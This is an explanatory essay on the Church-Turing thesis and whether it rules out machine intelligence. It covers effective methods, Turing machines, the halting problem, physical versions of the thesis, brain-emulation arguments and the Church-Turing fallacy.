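# Does the Church-Turing Thesis Rule Out Machine Intelligence? Possibility, Impossibility and the Burden of Proof

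## What the Church-Turing thesis says and does not say

According to the Church-Turing thesis, a Turing machine can calculate any function that a person can calculate by following exact instructions. A function here is any fixed pairing of inputs with outputs, such as each number with its square. A Turing machine is an idealised device that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, following a finite table of rules. The American logician Alonzo Church and the English mathematician Alan Turing independently proposed versions of the thesis in 1936.

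The thesis belongs to mathematical logic, but it also appears in arguments about whether machines can be intelligent. Some philosophers and scientists combine it with physics and conclude that a computer can do whatever a brain can do. Others reply that minds can do things Turing machines cannot, that the thesis has no bearing on minds, or that engineers could never build an intelligent machine even if a Turing machine could in principle reproduce human thought. Several claims now go by the name "Church-Turing thesis", and much of the disagreement depends on which one a writer means.

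### Effective methods

Church and Turing were both working on the *Entscheidungsproblem*, or decision problem, which the German mathematician David Hilbert had made famous in the 1920s. Hilbert wanted a method that a person could use to find out, in a finite number of steps, whether any given formula of a basic system of logic was provable. A mathematician could show that such a method existed by presenting one, but proving that none existed required an exact definition of "method", which nobody had yet.

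Logicians call the kind of procedure that Hilbert wanted an "effective method". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) lists four conditions for such a method. It must consist of a finite number of exact instructions. It must produce the result in a finite number of steps if carried out without error. A human being must be able to carry it out, at least in principle, with only paper and pencil. And it must demand no insight or ingenuity.

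Long multiplication is an effective method. So is the truth-table test in elementary logic, which determines whether a formula built from "and", "or" and "not" is true whichever of its variables are true or false. A person writes out one row for every combination of true and false, works out whether the formula is true in each row, and checks whether it is true in all of them. In principle this always gives the right answer, although the number of rows doubles with each extra variable.

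The fourth condition is the imprecise one, because "insight" has no exact meaning. Turing's achievement was to replace this condition with something a mathematician could reason about.

### A machine that adds 1

Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, started with a person doing sums on squared paper and simplified the activity. The paper becomes a tape of squares, each blank or containing one symbol. The person becomes a machine that scans one square at a time and is always in one of a finite number of internal states. Its state and the scanned symbol determine its next step, in which it may change the symbol, move one square left or right, and enter another state.

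A machine that adds 1 to a binary number shows how little this requires. Binary uses only the digits 0 and 1, and adding 1 works as in decimal, where you increase the last digit and carry if it is already at its maximum. The machine below starts in the state "seek" on the leftmost digit.

| State | Scanned symbol | Write | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seek | 0 | 0 | right | seek |
| seek | 1 | 1 | right | seek |
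| seek | blank | blank | left | carry |
| carry | 1 | 0 | left | carry |
| carry | 0 | 1 | none | halt |
| carry | blank | 1 | none | halt |

Suppose the tape holds 1011, which is eleven. The machine moves right over the four digits, reaches the blank square after them, steps back to the last digit and enters the state "carry". It reads 1, writes 0 and moves left, then does the same with the next 1. Then it reads 0, writes 1 and halts, after eight steps. The tape now holds 1100, which is twelve. If the tape had held 111, the carry would have passed the left end of the number, and the last row of the table would have supplied the extra digit to give 1000.

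Nothing in the table refers to numbers. The plus sign on the tape of a similar machine, which adds two numbers, likewise has no meaning for the machine and only separates one row of marks from another (jeapostrophe, 2013). The arithmetic comes from how people read the tape. With a different notation, the same function needs a different table. The University of Washington's *Turing Machine Example 2* represents a number by a row of that many 1s, so its machine needs only one working state to add 1, running to the end of the row and writing one more.

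A function is computable if some Turing machine can work it out for every input in this way, given enough time and tape.

### The universal machine

The add-one machine does one job. Turing next treated a machine's table as something that another machine could read. He coded each state and symbol in letters, strung the rows of the table together, and replaced the letters with digits, so that every machine had a whole number as its description. His first example, a machine that prints 0 and 1 alternately for ever, has a 47-digit description. The first ten digits, 3133253117, encode one row of the table: in state 1, on a blank square, print 0, move right, and go into state 2.

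Turing then showed how to construct a single machine, the universal machine, that takes any such description on its tape and produces whatever the described machine would have produced. It keeps a record of the described machine's current state and symbols on the tape, finds the row of the description that applies, carries it out, and records the new situation. Its fixed table acts as the hardware and the description on the tape acts as the program, which is why almost every modern digital computer is a universal machine in outline, except that its memory is limited.

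For the debate about intelligence, the universal machine also implies that if some Turing machine can perform an intellectual task, an ordinary computer with the right program and enough time and memory can perform it too.

### The halting problem

There are functions that no Turing machine can compute. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine, given the description of a Turing machine and an input, whether the machine will ever halt on that input. Suppose that some Turing machine, H, did this correctly in every case. We could then easily build another machine, D, that takes the description of any machine M and uses H to determine whether M halts when given its own description as input. If H outputs "halts", D goes into an endless loop. If H outputs "never halts", D halts. When D is given its own description, it therefore halts only if H outputs that D never halts,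 and loops forever only if H outputs that D halts. H is wrong in both cases, so no such machine exists.

Writers usually credit this result to Turing, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the halting problem to the American logician Martin Davis in the early 1950s. In *On Computable Numbers*, Turing proved a closely related result, that no machine can tell, for every machine, whether it will go on printing digits for ever. He worried that the quickest proof might leave readers feeling that "there must be something wrong", so he chose one that shows where the machine fails. An imaginary machine works through all machine descriptions in order, tests each one, and copies one digit from the output of each machine that passes. When it reaches its own description, its instructions require it to find a digit by first finding that same digit, so it never gets any further.

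The theorem rules out a single method that works for every case. Many particular cases are still easy to settle; the add-one machine, for instance, halts on every binary number. Turing used his result to show that no machine solves Hilbert's decision problem either.

### A claim about human clerks

Turing had now proved something about his machines. To conclude that Hilbert's problem has no effective method, he also needed the thesis that **every function that a person can calculate by an effective method is computable by a Turing machine.** The converse is easy to show, because a person with a pencil can work through the table of any Turing machine.

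In 1936 a "computer" was a person who did numerical calculation by rote, and businesses and government offices employed thousands of them. Turing's machine is an idealised model of such a person, one who never gets bored, never dies and never runs out of paper.

The main support for the thesis is that definitions based on very different ideas turned out to agree. Church used the lambda calculus, a notation that calculates by repeatedly substituting expressions into other expressions. A second definition used the recursive functions, which are built from very simple functions by a few fixed rules, such as defining each value from the one before it. Church and his student Stephen Kleene proved that these two definitions cover the same functions of the positive integers, and Turing proved that his machines compute those functions too. The logician Emil Post independently described an imaginary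 worker who moves among boxes and marks them, a model nearly identical to Turing's machine. Every later attempt at an exact definition has led to the same class of functions.

This agreement makes it very unlikely that the class is an accident of one notation. It does not rule out a mistake shared by all the definitions, as the logician Georg Kreisel objected in 1965, and a historical case gives his objection some force. In the 1920s a narrower class, the primitive recursive functions, might have looked like a complete account of what people can calculate by rule. In 1928 Hilbert's assistant Wilhelm Ackermann described a function outside that class that a person can still calculate by rule.

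Turing therefore also argued directly from what a clerk can do. In *On Computable Numbers* he observed that a person can distinguish only finitely many symbols and can take in only a limited number at a glance. For example, nobody can see at once whether two long rows of nines have the same length. The clerk's next action depends on the symbols in view and on a state of mind, and Turing took the number of relevant states of mind to be finite. Complicated operations break down into simple ones that change one symbol at a time. Given these limits, he showed how to design a machine that does the clerk's work. This is the better of the two arguments because it explains why the definitions should agree. The logician Kurt Gödel had found Church's proposal thoroughly unsatisfactory. According to Kleene, he seems to have accepted the thesis only after Turing's analysis.

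Turing did not regard these arguments as a mathematical proof. He wrote that all arguments for the thesis ultimately rest on intuition, and he later described a closely related claim as "something between a theorem and a definition". Some logicians have since tried to prove the thesis from axioms about calculation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reasonably replies that such a proof convinces only people who already accept that the axioms describe effective calculation correctly. Few people doubt the thesis itself, but some writers mistakenly take it to be about something other than what clerks can calculate.

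### Two claims about physics

Turing proved that his universal machine can compute whatever any *Turing machine* can compute, and he argued that Turing machines can do whatever rule-following clerks can do. Many writers have credited him with proving more. An older version of the entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Daniel Dennett, who wrote in 1991 that Turing had proven that his universal machine can compute whatever any computer of any design can compute. But a machine of some other kind might have a basic operation that no clerk could perform with paper and pencil, and the 1936 arguments do not cover that case.

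Church, Turing and Post were all analysing effective methods, so the agreement of their definitions is evidence about what effective methods can do. It does not support the broader claim that Turing machines are the most general machines possible, although the AI pioneer Allen Newell cited it as evidence for that claim in 1980. A machine that did something other than carry out an effective method would be consistent with the agreement.

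A limit on machines in general requires a separate thesis, the physical Church-Turing thesis, which is the claim that **no physical process computes a function that a Turing machine cannot compute.** The evidence for it has to come from physics. Robin Gandy, Turing's former doctoral student, made the best-known attempt to supply that evidence in 1980. He assumed, among other things, that a machine's parts have a minimum size and that signals have a maximum speed, and he proved that a Turing machine can calculate the behaviour of any device that satisfies his assumptions. His proof covers machines that work in separate steps, including those in which many parts change at once, which Turing's analysis of a single clerk did not obviously cover. It does not cover machines whose quantities vary continuously, and critics have found other kinds of device that do not satisfy his assumptions. The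 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the truth of the physical thesis as an open question. Nobody has built a device that exceeds the limit, though theorists have described several, which they call hypercomputers.

In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, the physicist David Deutsch (1985) also claimed that **a universal computing machine that operates by finite means can perfectly simulate every finitely realizable physical system.** Others now call this the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. "Finitely realizable" systems include every object anyone could experiment on. "Finite means" requires that only a finite part of the machine moves at each step, under a rule that can be stated finitely. Quanta Magazine (2015) gives a plainer version, in which a universal computer should be able to simulate any physical process.

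Deutsch's principle requires a machine to simulate a system perfectly, while the physical thesis is about computing functions, which means giving the right output for each input. A perfect simulation matches the system in every possible experiment, including the probabilities of the various results. Deutsch's principle also allows the universal machine to be something other than a Turing machine. He pointed out that a Turing machine cannot meet his requirement if classical physics is true, because a classical system can be in a continuous range of states, whereas a Turing machine has only as many possible finite inputs as there are whole numbers. He proposed a universal quantum computer instead.

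Quantum computers do not escape Turing's limit. Deutsch showed that when his quantum computer calculates functions of whole numbers, it computes exactly the functions that Turing machines compute. It can be faster at some tasks, and it can reproduce random processes that a Turing machine cannot reproduce perfectly because it is deterministic. A weaker claim is that a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any chosen degree of accuracy. Whether this is true is also an open question.

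Deutsch meant his principle as a statement about nature. He wrote that logic alone gives no reason for there to be any function that no physically possible machine can compute. Even addition, he added, is computable in practice only because the laws of physics happen to allow objects that behave like adding machines. The 1936 thesis could still be true if a discovery in physics refuted both physical claims, since a new kind of machine would not change what a clerk can compute with pencil and paper.

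### What "intelligence" and "possible" mean

Machine intelligence here means that a machine matches human performance across intellectual tasks, such as proving a theorem, diagnosing an illness, drafting a contract and learning an unfamiliar game. This definition fits the mathematics because theorems about computability concern which outputs follow from which inputs.

Whether such a machine would be conscious is a separate question. Someone might accept that a machine could do all of these things, and so be intelligent in the sense at issue, but deny that it would experience anything. No result about computable functions will settle whether that denial is correct.

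"Possible" also needs defining, because a machine can be logically possible without being physically possible. Something is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction. One example is the accelerating Turing machine, which performs its first step in one second and each later step in half the time of the one before, so that it completes infinitely many steps within two seconds. It could solve the halting problem by writing 0 on a chosen square, simulating the machine in question, and changing the 0 to 1 if that machine halted. After two seconds the square would show the right answer. This does not conflict with the earlier proof, which concerns ordinary Turing machines that must reach their answer after finitely many steps. But if the squares of the tape are all the same size, the accelerating machine's moving parts would have to speed up without limit, eventually exceeding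 the speed of light.

Something is physically possible if the laws of nature allow it, and practically possible only if people can also achieve it with realistic means. The truth-table test on a formula with ten variables is practically possible, since it has 1,024 rows and a patient clerk could finish it. The same test on a formula with 100 variables is physically possible, since no law forbids any of its steps, but it has 2<sup>100</sup> rows, or about 10<sup>30</sup>. A machine that checked a billion billion rows every second would need about 40,000 years to finish.

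A person who calls machine intelligence "impossible" could be denying any of the three kinds of possibility. Denying practical possibility is the weakest of these claims and depends most on the state of technology.

### The form of an impossibility argument

The Church-Turing thesis can help to show that machine intelligence is impossible only as part of a longer argument, with three premises:

1. Intelligence requires the ability to compute some function *f*.
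2. No Turing machine computes *f*.
3. No machine that people can build computes more than a Turing machine.

If all three are true, people cannot build an intelligent machine. The reasoning is valid, so a critic has to reject a premise.

The thesis bears only on the third premise, and the 1936 version is not enough by itself to support that premise because it concerns clerks. For ordinary digital computers the gap is easy to close, since a clerk with enough time could carry out each step that such a computer performs. For machines of every kind, the third premise needs the physical thesis. Neither version specifies what intelligence requires or identifies a function that Turing machines cannot compute. The dispute is therefore about the first two premises, and specifically about whether a single function makes both true.

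Functions that satisfy one premise and not the other are easy to find. If *f* is the halting problem, the second premise is a theorem, but the first requires an intelligent being to be able to tell, for every program, whether it halts. It is not obvious that people can do that. Consider a program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and halts if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture is the claim that there is no such number. Anyone who could solve the halting problem in general could settle the conjecture by examining this program, yet generations of mathematicians have failed to settle it since 1742. If *f* is instead something intelligent people certainly can do, such as arithmetic or playing legal moves in chess, the first premise is plausible and the second is false.

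The second premise faces a further obstacle. Any function with only finitely many possible inputs is computable, because a Turing machine's table can list the right answer for each one, however long the list is. A human being answers only finitely many questions in a lifetime, so no record of human achievements can show that people compute something that Turing machines cannot. Supporters of the argument have to appeal to what people could do in principle over an unlimited range of cases, as those who argue from Gödel's incompleteness theorem do with the truths of arithmetic.

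One could instead argue that human intelligence is computable but intractable, meaning that it needs more time or memory than any realistic machine could have. This argument has a different form because it drops the second premise and its conclusion is about practical possibility.

The physical thesis also creates a difficulty for anyone who uses it to support the third premise. It covers all physical processes, including those in the brain. If it is true, and if the brain alone produces human thought, then a Turing machine can compute every function that people compute, and the first two premises cannot both be true of human intelligence. A defender of the impossibility argument must hold either that human thought is not wholly physical, or that the brain uses a physical process that no Turing machine can simulate and that engineers will never be able to copy. The second option means giving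 up the physical thesis and defending the third premise on other grounds.

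## The argument that a computer can do whatever a brain can do

The idea that a Turing machine can match the processes in a brain is also the basis of a positive argument for machine intelligence. It has three premises:

1. The brain is a physical system, and the processes in it produce intelligent behaviour.
2. A universal machine with enough time and memory can simulate any physical system as accurately as necessary.
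3. An accurate enough simulation of a brain would perform as the brain does.

If all three are true, a computer with the right program could match human performance across intellectual tasks. Because the argument assumes "enough time and memory", its conclusion is only about what is possible in principle. Someone could accept that conclusion and still doubt that anybody will ever write the program.

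### Who defends the premises

The philosopher Chalmers (2010) calls this the emulation argument in *The Singularity*. He defines emulating a brain as simulating its internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. He supports the first premise with evidence from biology, where every organ, including the brain, appears to be a system of parts that interact according to laws. For the second, he claims that a computer can simulate microphysical processes, and therefore any machine made of them, to any desired accuracy. The third is true almost by definition for him, because he measures intelligence by behaviour alone and leaves consciousness aside.

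Chalmers also claims that people will be able to emulate a brain "before long", by which he means within centuries. This is a forecast about practical possibility, and it depends on progress in neuroscience and engineering. The argument about what is possible in principle does not require it.

McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) put forward a related idea in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, the document that launched artificial intelligence as a field. They based the project on the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can in principle be "so precisely described that a machine can be ...". They offered no proof, and called it a conjecture because they meant to work from it. The proposal also states a version of the second premise that covers only machines: if a machine can do a job, a programmer can make an automatic calculator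 simulate that machine.

Unlike the Dartmouth conjecture, which is about describing intelligence, the emulation argument is about describing a brain. A team might build an intelligent machine by copying the behaviour of every neuron in a brain and still be unable to say what learning or insight consists of. The conjecture could also be true even if nobody ever mapped a brain.

Deutsch's 1985 principle is the strongest form of the second premise, since under it every finitely realizable system can be simulated perfectly. In his essay "Creative Blocks", which the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form, he concluded that artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a program with every cognitive ability characteristic of people, "must be possible". He reasoned that some program on a general-purpose computer can emulate, in as much detail as desired, everything the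 laws of physics require objects to do. The philosopher John Searle had compared the idea that the mind is a computer program with older comparisons between the mind and steam engines or telegraph systems. Deutsch replied that universality is not a metaphor, because it follows from the known laws of physics.

"Must" is stronger than Deutsch's original paper allows. In 1985 he showed that quantum theory is compatible with his principle, but wrote that the question whether nature obeys it "must remain open" until physicists understand the universe better. Deutsch (2018) goes further in a lecture, *The Mathematicians’ Misconception*, saying that he proved Turing's conjecture from quantum theory, with a quantum computer in place of Turing's paper machine. He recalls that the referee of the 1985 paper disputed that this was Turing's conjecture, and some philosophers still deny that the Church-Turing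 thesis has any bearing on brains. In the same lecture he says he expects a better theory to replace quantum theory one day. His "must" therefore assumes that the known laws are right in this respect, so he has given a good reason to believe the claim but not a proof.

The first premise is also open to evidence. According to Chalmers, the most important remaining resistance comes from people who think the brain's work involves something non-mechanical, a view that goes naturally with dualism, the belief that mind is separate from matter. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) gave telepathy as an example of possible evidence against the premise. He mistakenly thought the statistical evidence for telepathy was overwhelming. If people accepted it, he wrote, the idea that our bodies simply obey the known laws of physics "would be one of the first to go". No such evidence against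 the premise has turned up, and neuroscientists explain what they can of the brain with ordinary chemistry and electricity.

### Continuous brains and digital machines

One objection to the second premise is that brains vary continuously and digital computers do not. Turing called a device a discrete-state machine if it jumps from one definite state to another. One of his examples is a wheel that clicks round a third of a turn every second unless a lever stops it. A short table gives the wheel's next position for each combination of its current position and the lever's. A digital computer can mimic the wheel by storing this table, and with enough speed and storage it can mimic any other discrete-state machine in the same way.

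The nervous system is not such a machine. As Turing admitted, a small error about the size of an impulse reaching a neuron may make a large difference to the impulse leaving it. If a computer has to round every quantity, one might expect its simulation of a brain to go wrong quickly.

Turing answered with a simpler continuous machine, the differential analyser, a calculating device that works with continuously varying quantities. No digital computer could predict exactly what a particular analyser would print. But it could give the right *sort* of answer. If an interrogator asked for the value of π, which is about 3.1416, Turing suggested that the digital machine should choose at random with these probabilities:

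| Answer | 3.12 | 3.13 | 3.14 | 3.15 | 3.16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.06 |

The answers average 3.1406 and scatter around the true value like readings from a slightly inaccurate instrument. An interrogator who saw only the typed answers would find it very difficult to tell the machines apart.

The example changes what "accurate enough" means in the second premise. A simulated brain has to respond as a particular person, or somebody equally capable, might have responded, but it doesn't have to reproduce exactly what that person would have said at a particular moment. Elsewhere in the paper, Turing observes that moving a single electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. If brains are that sensitive, a simulation would soon diverge from the original. But two physically near-identical brains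 would diverge for the same reason, and both would still be intelligent.

Turing's reply assumes that differences below a certain size act only as noise. This is easy to check for the analyser, because we know the value of π and can recognise an error, but nobody has a comparable check for a whole brain. Still, a critic would have to claim that human intelligence depends on the values of continuous quantities to more decimal places than any digital machine could store. That is hard to believe, because the random motion of molecules in warm brain tissue constantly disturbs those quantities.

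### Whether a simulated brain would think

A familiar objection to the third premise is that a simulation of a thing is not the thing, so a simulation of intelligence need not be intelligent. A reader who commented on Conscious Entities' *Why no AGI?* (2015), a blog post about Deutsch's essay, pointed out that computers do not get wet when they simulate the water cycle or live on light when they simulate photosynthesis.

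Whether a simulation can do what the original does depends on what the original produces. Rain is water, so simulated rain can't water a field. But a simulated adding machine produces the same sums as a real one, and a simulation can likewise produce real proofs, diagnoses and contracts. The complaint therefore fails if intelligence means performance, although it might succeed against consciousness, which could be more like wetness. Chalmers draws the same distinction when he sets aside the objections of Searle and another philosopher, Ned Block, who both argued that a system might behave exactly as we do without having a mind.

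Conscious Entities also objects that no list of atomic arrangements picks out all possible vehicles or all possible games, because these are defined by purposes and meanings, which a physical simulation might miss. The point about definitions is right, but a simulation does not need them. If a program simulated a lorry and its load atom by atom, the simulated load would arrive even if the program contained no definition of a vehicle. The objection is more serious for the Dartmouth conjecture, which does require someone to describe each feature of intelligence precisely.

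The same post offers "a kind of proof" that recognition, which it says underlies nearly all thought, cannot follow rules. To apply a rule, you must first recognise the things it applies to. If recognition also followed rules, you would have to recognise the things *those* rules applied to, and so on in a circle. A commenter replied that the process could end in something built into the brain. The add-one machine described earlier works this way. It needs no further rule to identify a 1 because it is built to respond to a 1 in a certain way.

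Turing distinguished "rules of conduct" from "laws of behaviour". Rules of conduct are precepts that a person can consciously follow, such as stopping at red lights. Laws of behaviour are laws of nature as they apply to a body; his example is that if you pinch a man he will squeak. Turing agreed that no set of rules of conduct could cover every situation, even for traffic lights. It does not follow that there are no laws of behaviour, and a brain simulation would use only laws of behaviour.

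### A table of every conversation

A Turing machine can compute any function with finitely many possible inputs by looking up the answers in a table. Computability therefore does not prevent a machine from performing tasks of limited length, and this conclusion does not depend on any assumption about brains.

Suppose two people exchange typed messages using 30 symbols: the 26 letters, a space, a full stop, a comma and a question mark. They stop after a total of 1,000 characters, roughly the length of a long paragraph. Whenever it is the second person's turn, the conversation so far is a string of at most 1,000 symbols, and there are only finitely many such strings. For each one, there is at least one reply that an intelligent person might give. A finite table can therefore pair every possible conversation so far with such a reply. A Turing machine can take the second person's place by finding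 the current conversation in the table on each turn and typing the reply listed for it.

Because each row contains the whole history, the machine can refer back to an earlier remark, admit a mistake or keep up a joke. If an able person had chosen the replies, the machine would converse as well as that person. The same construction works for a medical consultation or an oral examination in mathematics, and for any longer limit. It would work even if human beings had immaterial souls, since the table records only what they type. So a Turing machine can hold a bounded conversation, however the brain works.

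The table would be far too large to build. With an alphabet of 30 characters, there are 30<sup>1000</sup>, or about 10<sup>1477</sup>, possible histories of 1,000 characters, while the observable universe contains roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Even if each row took only one atom, the atoms would run out before the conversation reached 55 characters, the length of "Would you like to play a game of chess with me tonight?"

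In 1981 Block described a machine that converses by looking up its replies in a table, to show that something could converse sensibly without being intelligent. Many people agree with him. The computability argument does not depend on the table being intelligent. It shows only that any obstacle to machine conversation must be something other than computability, such as the size of the program.

A machine with a huge table need not be huge itself. Turing calculated that the computer then working at Manchester had about 2<sup>165,000</sup> possible states, or about 10<sup>50,000</sup>. A table with a row for each state would be far larger than the conversation table, yet people built and used the computer. Its designers specified its parts and connections, which determined the possible states, without writing out the states one by one.

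Most tables cannot be compressed like this, because there are far more possible tables than short programs. The finiteness argument alone gives no reason to think that the table of intelligent replies can be. The reason to think so is that, if the first premise is true, a human brain weighing about one and a half kilograms generates suitable replies to any of those 10<sup>1477</sup> histories, and it cannot be doing so by looking them up.

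### Finitely many brain states

The conversation table covers only what a person types. Extending the reasoning to the brain's internal workings requires that a brain also have finitely many distinguishable states. This seems doubtful at first, because positions and voltages appear to vary smoothly.

Deutsch appealed in 1985 to a result of the physicist Jacob Bekenstein, who had studied black holes. In the form that Deutsch used, the Bekenstein bound states that a system inside a surface of area *A* has at most

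*N* = e<sup>*Ac*³/4*ħG*</sup>

distinguishable states, where *c* is the speed of light, *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant from quantum theory and *G* is the constant of gravitation. The quantity *ħG*/*c*³ is an area of about 2.6 × 10<sup>−70</sup> square metres. To find the exponent, one divides the surface area by four times this amount.

A sphere with a radius of 10 centimetres can hold a human brain and has a surface area of about 0.126 square metres, which makes the exponent about 1.2 × 10<sup>68</sup>. Recording which state the brain is in would then take about 1.7 × 10<sup>68</sup> binary digits. A tighter version of the bound, which accounts for energy, gives about 4 × 10<sup>42</sup> binary digits for a brain of 1.5 kilograms in the same sphere. Both figures are far above anything a brain plausibly uses; Turing reported estimates of its storage capacity between 10<sup>10</sup> and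 10<sup>15</sup> binary digits, and favoured the lower ones. The argument here depends only on the number being finite.

In quantum theory, a system with finitely many distinguishable states can also be in any of a continuous range of combinations of them, and Deutsch's 1985 proof covers these combinations. His quantum computer combines a small set of basic operations on two-state units to approximate, as closely as desired, any change that quantum theory permits in a finite, isolated system. No real system is perfectly isolated, so its behaviour always includes some noise. Deutsch showed that a machine can match this noisy behaviour exactly by choosing at random, with suitable probabilities, among several approximations. The proof applies to every system with finitely many distinguishable states, and the Bekenstein bound suggests that this includes every system of limited size.

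An ordinary computer can approximate a brain's behaviour by arithmetic. Even if the laws of physics contained a number whose digits no Turing machine could generate, finitely many of its digits would be accurate enough for any given purpose, and a program could include them. So some program can approximate the behaviour of a brain of limited size, over a limited time and to a fixed accuracy.

Deutsch said that the bound holds if the theory of black hole thermodynamics is trustworthy. The result also provides little information about brains in particular, because it applies equally to a brick or a glass of water. It guarantees that a program exists but does not specify it.

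It also demands an enormous amount of computation. In a direct simulation of a quantum system on an ordinary computer, the number of values to track doubles with each additional two-state part. For 300 parts it is 2<sup>300</sup>, which exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe. A particle-by-particle simulation of a brain would therefore be as infeasible as the conversation table. Anyone who hopes to emulate a brain in practice has to work at a coarser level, perhaps that of neurons and their connections, and then the third premise needs evidence. Experiments would have to show whether a model that leaves out most of the chemistry behaves like the original, as almost nobody doubts a perfect physical copy would.

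### Universality does not supply the program

The Commodore 64, a home computer released in 1982, was a universal machine except that its memory was limited to 64 kilobytes. With an endless supply of disks and someone to change them, it could have carried out any computation that a later computer can. If a program for human-level intelligence exists, the Commodore could have run it, very slowly. But owning one did not bring anyone closer to having that program, because universality applies equally to all programs and does not identify the one that somebody wants.

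Turing wrote that a digital computer can mimic any discrete-state machine, but that someone must program it "afresh for each new machine". He thought the remaining problem was mainly one of programming, and the other defenders of the argument agree. McCarthy and colleagues wrote in 1955 that the major obstacle was people's inability to write programs that took full advantage of the machines they had. In 2010 Chalmers called software the biggest bottleneck and added that no one had come close to finding the right algorithms. Deutsch wrote in the essay carried by the Oxford Martin School that no one in 2012 was any better at programming an AGI than Turing would have been. These judgements predate today's AI systems, but they show that these writers expected universality to accomplish little without further ideas.

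Turing estimated the work needed to program a machine to play his imitation game, in which it tries to pass for a human being in typed conversation. He guessed that the machine would need no more than 10<sup>9</sup> binary digits of storage, and he produced about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people working for fifty years might finish, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". He preferred to write a simple program resembling a child's mind and then educate it. The experimenters would try several such programs, keep the ones that learned best and change them.

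Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, doubts that any plan of testing and rewarding will produce an AGI. He holds that an AGI has "no specifiable functionality", meaning that no fixed test can determine the correct output for each input. The designers of a chess program can state its goal in advance, but an AGI, as he conceives of it, might decide in the middle of a game to try for the most interesting position or to invent a new game. If he is right, developers cannot reach AGI in the usual way, by defining a target and training a program towards it. That would be an objection only to a method of finding the program. Deutsch still affirms in the same essay that the program exists, writing that all thinking is computation and so human brains can think anything that an AGI can, given enough speed and memory.

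Turing gave a reason to doubt that one could work out the program by observing what people do. He had put a program on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, that answered any sixteen-figure number with another. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict its replies to other numbers. Behaviour may therefore not reveal the program that produces it, even when that program is short. Copying the brain's structure would avoid this problem, but would require equations and measurements of a living brain that nobody has.

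For the same reason, the argument does not support the stronger claim that AGI is "inevitable but very hard", which the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks* lists among the points from a talk by Deutsch. A program can exist in the mathematical sense without anyone ever finding it.

### The brain as an existence proof

Deutsch's principle covers every finite physical system, which is far more than an argument about the brain needs. Conscious Entities remarks that one could establish the possibility of thinking machines "by merely pointing out" that the brain thinks. This is an existence proof, which shows that something can happen by giving a case in which it does. Brains are made of common elements, run on about 20 watts, and arose without a designer. If the first premise is true, the laws of nature allow matter to be intelligent, and no theorem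 about computation is needed to show this.

How much the existence proof shows depends on what counts as a machine. When Turing tried to define the word, he wanted to allow every kind of engineering and to exclude "men born in the usual manner". But engineers might one day grow a complete person from a single skin cell, and he was not inclined to call that "constructing a thinking machine". He therefore restricted the question to digital computers. With a looser definition, the existence proof succeeds easily, but it may show only that people could grow a brain.

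Existence proofs also give little information about other ways of getting the same result. The Sun shows that nuclear fusion can release energy, but it relies on a gravitational pull that no power station could reproduce. Brains might likewise depend on something that digital computers lack. The physicist Roger Penrose holds that thought relies on quantum processes that no algorithm captures, though he allows that the brain is a mechanical system. Chalmers replies that, if so, engineers could build artificial systems that exploit the same processes, and these would be intelligent machines even though they would not be computers in the ordinary sense.

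The step from brains to digital computers requires the second premise, but only for the parts of the brain that affect performance. The premise need not hold for black holes, and the simulation need not be perfect. Ordinary quantum effects in the brain would not defeat it either, since a quantum computer computes the same functions as a Turing machine. A critic would have to identify a process that affects how well people reason and that a digital machine cannot approximate closely enough to match their reasoning. Penrose believes that human mathematics provides evidence of such a process.

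## The objection that the thesis does not apply to brains

Some philosophers think the Church-Turing thesis supports neither side of this dispute. It concerns what a clerk can calculate by following exact instructions with paper and pencil. Neurons do not follow written instructions, so nobody can infer from the thesis alone whether a computer can do everything a brain does. If this view is right, a brain that no Turing machine could simulate is conceivable, and only physics and neuroscience can show whether human beings have one.

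### The Church-Turing fallacy

The philosopher Copeland, in *Turing's O-machines, Searle, Penrose and the Brain*, proposed the name "Church-Turing fallacy" for the belief that the thesis, or some theorem of Church's or Turing's, guarantees that a Turing machine can simulate the brain. The reasoning usually goes as follows:

1. The brain is a mechanism that behaves in a regular way.
2. A Turing machine can calculate whatever a clerk can calculate by an effective method.
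3. Therefore, a Turing machine can simulate the brain.

The conclusion does not follow without the further premise that a clerk with unlimited time and paper could calculate what the brain does. That premise may well be true, but it is a claim about the brain, and neither Church nor Turing argued for it in 1936. Chalmers and Deutsch avoid the fallacy because they base their claims about simulation on physics.

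The premise about the brain is easy to leave out. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini, who has written against the fallacy, found it in print under his own name, in his article on artificial intelligence for *The Philosophy of Science: An Encyclopedia* (2006). The printed article inferred from Turing's thesis alone that a stored-program computer can carry out every computation that fits in its memory "and can reproduce mental processes". His manuscript had made the claim about mental processes in a separate sentence, on the condition that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts's 1943 theory, that mental processes are computations in networks of neurons, was also correct. Piccinini explains in a blog post, *Did I Commit the Church-Turing Fallacy?*, that somewhere in the editing the two sentences were merged and the condition was dropped, and that he had no proofs to correct.

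Piccinini (2007), in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, suggests that the earliest example may be a passage that the mathematician John von Neumann published in 1951. McCulloch and Pitts's networks can compute whatever a Turing machine can, provided they have a tape to write on. Von Neumann concluded that some finite neural network can realise anything that people can put "completely and unambiguously" into words. If this means anything for which they can give an effective method, he was right, but the claim then applies to the brain only if the brain follows effective methods, which was the point at issue. He was wrong if he meant anything that they can describe exactly, because no such network computes the halting function, which has the value 1 if a given program halts on a given input and 0 if it does not.

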